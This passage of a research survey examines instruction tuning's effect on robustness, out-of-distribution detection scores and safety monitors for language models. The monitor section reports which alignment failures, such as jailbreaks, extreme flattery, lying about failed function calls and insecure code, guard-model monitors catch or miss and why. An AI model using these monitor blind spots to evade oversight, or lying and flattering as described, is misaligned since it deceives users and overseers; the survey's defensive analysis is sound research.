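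Kodavali and Singh also altered instructions, for example by changing a ban on commas to a ban on semicolons. They conclude that tuned models are more resilient to such changes. But these changes create new instructions rather than damaged ones, and one would expect models trained to follow instructions to score higher on them.

### Where base models seem to do better

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base model won on GSM8K in seven of the eight pairs, often by about 30 points. With eight examples, each side won four. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

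| Model | Base, no examples (%) | Tuned, no examples (%) | Base, eight examples (%) | Tuned, eight examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on examples and the advantages of tuning are brittle. Their scores are hard to accept as a measure of reasoning, though, because without examples, the tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned version of a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

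The researchers also tested the base and tuned models differently. The score is Pass@20, which counts a question as solved if any of 20 answers is right. For base models, they started each of the 20 answers with a different first token. For tuned models, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. A token that was half as likely as the top token becomes about a millionth as likely, so a tuned model's 20 answers were probably almost the same.

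This matters a great deal for Pass@20. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{20} = 98.8\%$$

With 20 identical attempts, it stays at 20%. Real attempts from a base model are not fully independent, but they varied much more. Munjal and colleagues leave using the same sampling method for both kinds of model to future work.

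The answer format also differed. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and software tried to repair malformed output. Base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first answer. Eight solved examples may have helped the tuned models mainly by showing what a final answer should look like.

On MedCalc, a medical calculation benchmark, base models outscored their instruction-tuned versions in six of eight comparisons when the prompt included no solved examples. Kimi-K2 scored 76.22% before tuning and 70.11% after. Adding one solved example narrowed the gap for Qwen3-14B from 9.94 points to 2.86, but widened it for Kimi-K2 from 6.11 to 14.61. The same sampling mismatch affects these results. Some of the figures also look wrong, since two unrelated base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, have identical scores in six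 of the seven categories.

The study shows that a base model can solve many of these problems with enough varied attempts, but it doesn't establish that tuning made the models worse at solving them.

### Sensitivity to wording and to the supplied text

Better evidence that tuning can reduce robustness comes from researchers who tuned the models themselves. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, started from five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and used three sets of instructions, which gives 15 combinations. They varied how much the prompt and the response count in training:

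$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log P + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log P\Bigr)$$

Each sum runs over the tokens of that part, and $N$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Conventional tuning gives prompt tokens no weight ($\lambda_p = 0$) and response tokens full weight ($\lambda_r = 1$). Varying both weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 gave 35 usable settings and 525 tuned models.

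The team then measured sensitivity to misspellings, rewording and changes of format that kept the meaning of a prompt. Conventional tuning gave the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations, though this is weak evidence against it because it was compared with 34 other settings. More importantly, conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than the base model they came from, and for Llama-3-8B this was true with all three sets of instructions. Lower weights on the response consistently reduced sensitivity.

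Tuning can also change how much a model relies on the text in its prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested prompts whose text contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Models relied more on the prompt text early in tuning, then less, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. The pattern appeared in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with three common tuning datasets.

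Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples in which the text matches facts the model has already memorized. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France and the question is about the capital, the model can answer from the passage or from memory. Training rewards both equally, so such examples do not train the model to rely on the passage over memory. Remedies based on this analysis brought limited gains.

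The make-up of the tuning data affects how models use text supplied in the prompt. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned on examples with supplied text rely more on that text and less on memory. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at using information from the prompt when it used the chat template. The 2024 version of the paper reports that few instructions in three tuning datasets depended on supplied text. Marking the ones that did with a special token helped models use such text when a later prompt contained the same token.

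### Changed answers behind a stable average

Even a model whose average score hardly moves can change many of its answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. They used ten such texts and asked each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$. Instability is the average size of this change, whatever its direction:

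$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in score among the worst-affected 10% of questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the added text changes one from always right to always wrong and another from always wrong to always right. The average score doesn't change, but instability is 20% and worst-tail degradation is 100%. Random variation between samples would make both measures positive even if the text had no effect, so the researchers estimate the effect of this variation and subtract it.

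On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average score of gpt-4.1 did not change, but its instability was 4.3%, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points on average. With step-by-step reasoning, these figures fell to 1.3% and 6.4 points. Without reasoning, the newer gpt-5.5 was more stable than gpt-4.1, at 2.4% and 10.0 points. Different models changed their answers to different questions, with an average correlation of zero between models, so it is not possible to predict where a model will fail from the questions alone.

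Two pairs of open models allow a comparison of base and tuned versions on MMLU:

| Model | Normal score (%) | Average change | Instability (%) | Worst-tail degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (tuned) | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B (base) | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B-it (tuned) | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

The tuned Gemma model is less stable than the base model, even though it scores much higher and has slightly better retention. Averages alone would therefore make it look more robust. Zhang and colleagues also followed Olmo-3-7B through its training and found that instability rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference tuning.

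Part of this rise may occur because tuned models are more confident. For open models and multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability of the right option instead of counting correct answers. If the added text lowers this probability from 95% to 5% in a tuned model and from 55% to 45% in a base model, the answer may change in both, but the tuned model's change counts nine times as much. Kamijo and colleagues found signs that tuning makes models more certain of their next token in three of four families, so using probabilities could distort the comparison. Counting changed answers would show whether it does.

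### Why the results conflict

The comparisons of base and tuned models control different things:

| Study | Prompt format | Examples in the prompt | Producing and scoring answers | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamijo and colleagues | same | two | same | four |
| Kodavali and Singh (MMLU) | same questions, use of chat template not stated | none | same software | three |
| Munjal and colleagues | different | none, one or eight | different | five |
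| Chatterjee and colleagues | same prompts and variants | not varied | same | three |
| Zhang and colleagues (open models) | same fixed answer layout | not varied | same | three |

Goyal and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing stages of the same tuning process, so the pretraining is the same throughout. Kamijo and colleagues matched the prompts, examples and scoring, so their result deserves more weight than that of Munjal and colleagues. But an identical prompt isn't equally familiar to both models, and results from a few model families may not apply to others. For example, under the same conditions, tuning made a large difference in Gemma-3-12B and almost none in Llama-3.1-8B.

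The chat template can help or harm a tuned model. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's own chat format with the plain-text Alpaca format on two collections of tasks. On one collection, the chat format scored 0.21 and the Alpaca format 0.31, with the largest losses on tasks that needed output in a fixed structure. The two formats scored almost the same on the other collection.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that using the chat template in CV screening improved a measure the paper calls validity from 0.622 to 0.781 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.287 to 0.576 in Gemma-2-2B. But the template made only Llama's decisions more stable. When a CV presented the same skills differently, Llama changed its decision in 29.6% of cases, down from 35.7% without the template, while Gemma changed its decision in 45.6%, up from 36.3%.

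No single template would make all comparisons fair. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. It is better to run both the base and the tuned model with and without the chat template, as *As a Language Model* (2026) does in a study of how models talk about themselves, because this helps separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. Safety training can also be less effective when requests come in unfamiliar formats, so results from ordinary prompts may not apply to those formats.

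The way answers are extracted can by itself create or hide a difference between base and tuned models. Munjal and colleagues tested the tuned Qwen3-14B on a set of mathematics problems and on versions altered to defeat familiar solution methods. With one grading program, the model scored 78.00% on the original problems and 39.78% on the altered ones, retaining 51% of its accuracy. With another, it scored 84.40% and 68.10%, retaining 81%. The base model's lead over the tuned model on the original problems was 10.8 points with the first program and 0.8 with the second.

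In *LANTERN*, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.35% on normal MMLU-Pro questions and 22.17% after Kodavali and Singh added typos to a tenth of the words. They describe the model as robust on this test, but it is much more likely that the two runs differed in set-up or scoring. Typos should not triple a model's score, and the score without typos is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

A model that gets the format wrong can also appear to have made the wrong decision. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) asked models to apply fixed rules to cases in healthcare, finance and education and to follow a structured response format. A base model failed to follow the protocol in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for tuned models. They conclude that tuning is necessary for this kind of rule-following. This conclusion is reasonable if other software has to process the output,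 but a badly formatted response can still contain the right decision. Adding an emotional story to a case hardly changed the tuned models' decisions, but we can't tell from the format failures whether it would have changed the base model's.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a method that improves answers by skipping or repeating some of a model's layers. In the original set-up, the method's learned controller improved results only by correcting the format of the answers, and using one fixed choice of layers for all questions worked better than the controller.

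### Does training on noisy instructions help?

If training on clean instructions makes a model sensitive to errors, developers could include errors in the training data. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried this in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 and two Llama-3.1 base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of 122,806 examples. They damaged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, and left the responses unchanged.

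The clearest benefit was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training | Normal instructions (%) | All instructions damaged (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 66.7 | 54.9 | 82 |
| Tuned on clean instructions | 66.8 | 50.6 | 76 |
| Half of the instructions damaged | 67.0 | 54.8 | 82 |
| All instructions damaged | 66.6 | 53.8 | 81 |

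Clean tuning left the normal score unchanged but made the model more sensitive to damaged instructions. Adding noise to the training data brought its robustness back to the base model's level, but no higher. Noisy tuning helped much less in other tests. On MMLU with all instructions damaged, the same model scored 68.9% after clean tuning and 69.2% after fully noisy tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding scores were 56.5% and 56.8%.

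The GSM8K results are hard to interpret. Before tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 79.9% with normal instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were damaged, and 42.7% when all were. More damage should not help a model, so something other than the noise, perhaps the prompt format or the scoring, must affect these scores. Noisy training hardly changed these scores.

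## How can one tell whether a single input is out-of-distribution?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew which inputs were unusual because they had made them that way, but a deployed system has to assess each prompt as it arrives. A detector gives the prompt a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The main scores are perplexity and various distances between hidden states, and each gives ordinary values to some very strange prompts. Even when a detector correctly flags a prompt as unusual, the model may still answer it well.

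### Perplexity

The simplest score is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity,

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. It needs only token probabilities, not hidden states. Flagging prompts with high perplexity catches random tokens but misses repetition. If a model predicts every copy of a repeated token with probability 0.98, the perplexity is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. That probability is realistic: when *AnomaLLMy* (2024) asked GPT-4 to repeat single tokens, its top choice had an average probability of 97.85%. By comparison, the base model Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 5.35 on ordinary books and mathematical texts. The run of copies therefore looks more normal than any book, even though its hidden states may have grown abnormally large.

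Repeating a long sequence can also lower a model's perplexity. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) studied protein language models, which process amino acids instead of words. Their main model, ESM2, is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden position from the sequence on both sides. Its pseudo-perplexity, computed by hiding one position at a time, fell to about 1 when they wrote a protein sequence twice in a row. The same happened with doubled random sequences, although a single random sequence had a much higher pseudo-perplexity than a natural protein. ESM2 was copying the hidden amino acid from the other copy of the sequence. Its predictions became uncertain again when the researchers also hid the matching position in that copy, but not when they hid a different one.

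They also tested ProGen2, which predicts from left to right like a chatbot. Its perplexity fell sharply but not to 1, because the model has no earlier copy to use when it predicts the first one. If a model predicts the second copy perfectly, the average $\ell$ halves and the perplexity falls to its square root, for example from 16 to 4.

Language models can also assign low perplexity to repetitive text. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating the last token of a sentence once lowered perplexity significantly. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), the two human-written snippets with the lowest perplexity under the small base model Pythia-70M were repetitions of one short string. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B to score machine-written answers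 and discounted the results because incoherent, repetitive answers could get low perplexity.

A detector should therefore flag perplexity that is too low as well as too high. This creates a new kind of false alarm, because perplexity can also approach 1 on text that a model has memorised, as the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) points out. For example, the detector would flag a famous poem even though it is well within the training distribution.

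A two-sided test would also miss some long runs. A model may stop assigning a high probability to another copy, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did after about 250. If the probability of another copy is 0.9 for the first 250 copies and 0.001 for the next 100, the perplexity of the whole run is 1.1 after 250 copies and 7.8 after 350, which is unremarkable for prose.

### Typicality

Information theory provides a basis for the two-sided test. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 tries. Nearly all real sequences contain some tails, usually around ten. They belong to the typical set, which consists of the sequences whose average surprise is close to the expected value, the entropy $H$:

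$$H - \epsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) \;\le\; H + \epsilon$$

For this coin, $H$ is 0.325. The average surprise of 100 heads is 0.105, so the most probable sequence is not typical.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to image models. One model, trained on photographs of subjects such as frogs and ships, gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generated anything like a house number. The paper's test flags an input when $|\ell(x) - H|$ exceeds a threshold. $H$ is estimated from the training data, and the threshold is set with held-out data. With Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity of 5.35 as the reference, $H$ is $\ln 5.35 \approx 1.68$. The repeated token has an $\ell$ of 0.02, so the difference is 1.66 and the test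 would probably flag it.

A fixed $H$ suits language poorly, since a contract is more predictable than a poem. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that when a language model generates a long text, the log-perplexity converges to the average entropy of the model's own next-token distributions along that text. Each text could therefore have its own expected value, with no need for reference data. However, this version is much less sensitive to repetition, because repetition lowers the entropy as well as the log-perplexity. If the repeated token has probability 0.98 and one other token has the remaining 2%, the entropy is about 0.10 and the difference shrinks from 1.66 to 0.08.

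Both versions reduce a text to an average, so they miss unusual texts that are about as predictable as normal ones.

### Distances between hidden states

Other detectors compare the prompt's hidden state $h$ with those of reference prompts. To get one vector per prompt, they usually average over the tokens or take the last token. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

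where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances of 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, so its distance is 1. The point (0, 5) is at distance 5, although it is closer to the mean on an ordinary ruler.

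This scaling can matter a great deal. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using vectors from a sentence-embedding model. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC was 0.733 for ordinary distance from the mean and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

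A small Mahalanobis distance can also be abnormal. In a Gaussian distribution with $D$ dimensions, most points lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from the mean, or 64 for hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. A prompt at distance 5 would be extremely unusual, but detectors normally flag only large distances.

Mahalanobis distance also treats the reference data as a single cloud. If half the reference prompts lie near −10 on some axis and half near 10, a prompt at 0 is at distance zero from the mean even though no reference prompt is nearby. Nearest-neighbour distance handles this case. It is

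$$d_k(h) = \lVert h - r_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference vector. Here the prompt at 0 would be about 10 from its neighbours. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores the scale of each direction, so it would rate (10, 0) in the earlier example as more unusual than (0, 5) if the reference prompts were all near the mean. It also rates rare but legitimate subjects as unusual when the reference set has few examples of them.

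Cosine distance compares only directions:

$$d_{\cos}(h, r) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

It can't detect a change in length alone, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) are at distance zero.

### Which layer and which tokens?

Whether a detector flags an input can depend on which layer it uses. Models can reassemble a split word as they process it, so a detector in an early layer could flag the prompt while one in a late layer does not. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the Mahalanobis distance over intermediate layers gives a better signal than using the last layer alone.

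The best layer also varies between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors all of them.

Averaging a text's token vectors can erase the difference between ordinary and unusual texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. In ordinary texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while in unusual texts they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every text then averages to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds.

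Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a direction $w$ and token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, it computes

$$m(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, w \cdot z_j)}\,(w \cdot z_i)$$

so that tokens pointing along $w$ count more. It computes the same quantity over all the reference tokens together, squares the difference and adds up the squares for many directions, which it learns from ordinary texts alone. With $\beta = 0$ every token counts equally, and with as many directions as dimensions the method reduces to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

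In the example, take $w$ = (1, 1) and $\beta$ = 1. For an ordinary text, the products $w \cdot z_i$ are 2 and −2, and $m$ is 1.93. For an unusual text, both products and $m$ are 0. The reference value is 1.93, so the squared difference is 0 for the ordinary text and 3.7 for the unusual one.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on news articles. The unusual texts were news from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary texts, the detectors wrongly accepted these shares of the unusual ones:

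| Detector | Using the input's hidden states (%) | Using the generated summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | not tested | 63.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 60.6 | 39.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 39.7 | 41.5 |
| AP-OOD | 4.7 | 16.3 |

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42, worse than guessing, because summaries of unusual articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of ordinary ones. AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller in a translation model. When it used the model's output, it wrongly accepted 70.4% of unusual texts, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. The main tests used models with a separate encoder for the input, unlike current chatbots, but the researchers also ran a check on Pythia-160M, a small base model.

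### Comparison with a normal run

When only the structure of a prompt is unusual, as in parallel encoding, reference prompts are unnecessary. The software can run the same text through the model in the normal way and compare the two runs directly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, define two suitable measures. Let $h_t$ and $\hat{h}_t$ be the hidden states of token $t$ in one layer of the normal and the altered run, and let $a_{tj}$ and $\hat{a}_{tj}$ be the attention weights of one head. Then

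$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{h_t \cdot \hat{h}_t}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert\hat{h}_t\rVert}, \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\log\frac{a_{tj}}{\hat{a}_{tj}}$$

The second measure, attention divergence, is zero if the attention is identical and grows as attention moves elsewhere. If a token's attention weights change from 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 to 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, attention entropy stays the same, but the divergence is 2.27.

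Dong and colleagues compared two models on the same text rather than two encodings of the text. They changed the rotary encoding of the base model Llama-3-8B so that it could take longer prompts, then trained it on long texts. For the 128,000-token version, hidden-state similarity to the original model was 0.83 before this training and 0.94 after. Across many extended models, those with hidden states closer to the original's generally kept more of their MMLU score. This supports using low similarity as a warning sign, although changes to weights and changes to structure may do different kinds of damage.

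Under parallel encoding, the divergence is infinite for tokens in later pieces, because they give zero attention to earlier pieces that they would normally attend to. Computing it only for the question's tokens avoids this, because they attend to every piece in both runs. Hidden-state similarity is less informative for attention sinks, because their very large components hide differences in the others.

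A normal run also requires the computation that parallel encoding was meant to save, so the comparison is more useful for research than for live monitoring. Closeness to a normal run doesn't guarantee a good answer either, as Peng and colleagues found when they repaired cached passages.

### How well do detectors find unsafe inputs?

Trust the Typical, a system by Ganguly and colleagues, treats unsafe prompts as atypical. Its reference set contains about 40,000 safe requests and no harmful examples. Three embedding models turn each text into a vector. Around every reference vector, the system draws the smallest ball that contains that vector's nearest neighbours, then counts how many of these balls contain the new prompt. It also draws a ball around the new prompt and counts the reference vectors inside. It uses a standard statistical method to estimate which results are normal for safe text.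 The size of the ball around the new prompt depends on the other prompts in the test batch, so the verdict isn't based on that prompt alone.

The table gives the share of safe prompts that each system flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. It compares the version of the system that uses a one-class support vector machine with the best result from any competing system.

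| Benchmark | Trust the Typical (%) | Best competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Davidson | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| CivilComments | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| XSTest | 87.6 | 73.8 |

These error rates can't be compared with those for AP-OOD, which count unusual texts wrongly accepted rather than ordinary texts wrongly flagged. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold improvement over the best baseline on OffensEval, but that comparison leaves out Perspective API, a commercial service included in their results. The improvement over Perspective API is 26-fold.

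A more serious problem is that the harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from the same collections of requests as the reference set. OffensEval, for example, consists of social media posts, so a detector could do very well on it by distinguishing posts from requests, without recognising that the posts are offensive. Testing the detector on harmless posts from the same source would show whether it does this. In one test, the safe and harmful texts both came from a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and no method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the many profanities among the preferred answers.

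In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested detectors added to a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have seen so many kinds of failure that failures new to them are hard to find. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of training, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed function calls. Their benchmark scores whole conversations, including the assistant's answers.

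They added the detector's score to the guard's, with a weight chosen without using any of the seven test sets, and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They also translated safe conversations into Swahili to see how many harmless but unusual ones each monitor would flag. With monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Monitor | Failures caught (%) | Harmless Swahili flagged (%) |
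|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Guard and both | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili references | 44.8 | 7.6 |

Adding both detectors to a guard model improves detection modestly on average but much more for jailbreaks, where the share caught rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. A Qwen2.5 guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught 36.7% of failures, about as many as the 32-billion-parameter version with no detector (36.0%). Even with the detectors, no monitor built from Gemma 2 9B caught more than 1.8% of insecure code.

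Perplexity worked best when many tokens were surprising, as in flattering answers. In a conversation about a failed function call, only a few tokens are unusual, so they have little effect on the average over the whole conversation.

If 5% of a service's traffic were in a language missing from the reference data, a monitor with the 98.4% false-alarm rate would flag nearly all of it. That is about five times as many conversations as it would flag in ordinary traffic, where it is set to flag 1%. Adding twenty reference examples in the missing language removed most of the false alarms, but this was possible only because the researchers already knew which language to add.

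### Does an unusual input make the model fail?

Unusual inputs often do not cause a model to fail. Sending a prompt twice lowers its perplexity and usually improves the answers of chat models that don't reason first. Splitting text into single characters made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better at counting letters. Both kinds of prompt are unusual, but a detector that predicted failure on them for that reason would be wrong.

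Models also fail on ordinary sentences. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) asked seven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to interpret idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the US government). They then trained small classifiers to predict each model's errors from the probabilities the model assigned to the input tokens before it answered.

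One classifier used only the average log-probability, which carries the same information as perplexity. Another also used the peak surprise and the entropy of the predictions, among other features of the sentence. A third had separate features for the phrase in question and the words around it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the F1 scores for predicting errors (which combine the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right) were:

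| Test set | Average log-probability | Sentence features | Features of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE (idioms) | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| MOH-X (metaphors) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| TroFi (metaphors) | 0.0 | 20.9 | 42.1 |
| PUB 14 (metonymy) | 74.8 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| ConMeC (metonymy) | 9.5 | 45.9 | 48.9 |

The average clearly discards useful information, at least for idioms and metaphors. But F1 also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If a model errs on a share $e$ of questions, a classifier that always predicts an error scores

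$$F_1 = \frac{2e}{1+e}$$

For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on ConMeC, all three simple baselines scored 98.9, which is what this formula gives if the model is wrong 98% of the time. A classifier can score this high without any information about the input. A score of zero may be partly due to a better model making so few errors that a cautious classifier never predicts one. Comparisons within a row of the table are fairer because they involve the same model errors. Even the better classifiers had to learn from labelled errors on the same task, which an ordinary OOD detector doesn't have.

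OOD scores applied to a generated answer modestly predict whether it is wrong. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on commonsense questions. The answer's perplexity separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.63. Their best score, which reached 0.69, measures how far the final hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most likely one. Both results are better than guessing but too weak to rely on for individual answers.

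### Unusual compared with what?

The Swahili test shows how much the result depends on the reference data. Adding 20 examples to the reference set turned most of the same conversations from unusual to ordinary. Researchers can also choose a reference set that is more relevant to whether the model will succeed. *LPDS* (2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new version of a problem and the versions that the model has already answered correctly.

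A large model's full training data are hard to use as the reference. Liu and colleagues note that the data are often secret, too large to process, and so diverse that a sample may be misleading. One of their scores needs the average hidden state over the training data. The score had an AUROC of 0.63 when they estimated that average from questions of the same kind, and 0.66 when they instead used a value derived from the model's output weights, without any data.

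Hofmann and colleagues point out that training in several stages makes it harder to choose a reference distribution. For an instruction-tuned model, the reference could be pretraining text, formatted conversations, or both. If it is only conversations, a bare paragraph from a web page may count as unusual for the tuned model, although it is normal for the base model.

A request's perplexity under a tuned model is also a doubtful measure of how familiar the request is from tuning, because supervised fine-tuning usually excludes requests from the loss. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their perplexity detector to predict entire conversations, including the user's messages.

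Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, and the evidence on whether this helps detection is mixed. Ganguly and colleagues cite work by Uppaal, Hu and Li in which pretrained models separated subject areas cleanly and fine-tuning broke up these clusters. In tests by Feng and colleagues, however, the monitor caught 44.8% of failures with Mahalanobis distances computed from the fine-tuned guard's last token, and 39.4% with distances computed from the pretrained model's last token. The guard had been trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations at that token. When Feng and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the monitor caught 39.3% with either model.

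Raw distances from a base model and its tuned version are not directly comparable, because each model has its own mean and covariance. A distance of 70 might be common in one and rare in the other. A fairer comparison would run each model on reference prompts in its usual format and report the percentage that lie further out than the new prompt. If 30% lie further out in the base model and 1% in the tuned one, the prompt is more unusual for the tuned model.

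## How far do real users' prompts drift from the training data, and what does it cost?

A model can face a distribution shift even if every prompt it receives is ordinary. If developers tune it on homework questions and people then use it mainly to write advertisements, a detector that scores one input at a time could miss the change, so researchers must compare whole sets of prompts. Seegmiller and Preum did this in April 2026 with real chatbot prompts and reported that models lost 73% of comparisons on average after a shift. They measured the shift carefully, but it is much less clear how much harm it did.

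### Four measures of shift

Their framework, LENS, compares 1,000 training prompts (a sample from P) with 1,000 prompts from later use (a sample from Q).

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced the first measure, MAUVE, to compare machine-written text with human text. MAUVE turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors from both sets into clusters and compares how often each set falls into each cluster. In LENS, the vectors are the tuned model's own last-layer hidden states, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. Suppose there are three clusters:

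| Set | Programming | Stories | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts (P) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Later prompts (Q) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Equal mixture (R) | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far P is from the mixture:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.35} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.35} = 0.066$$

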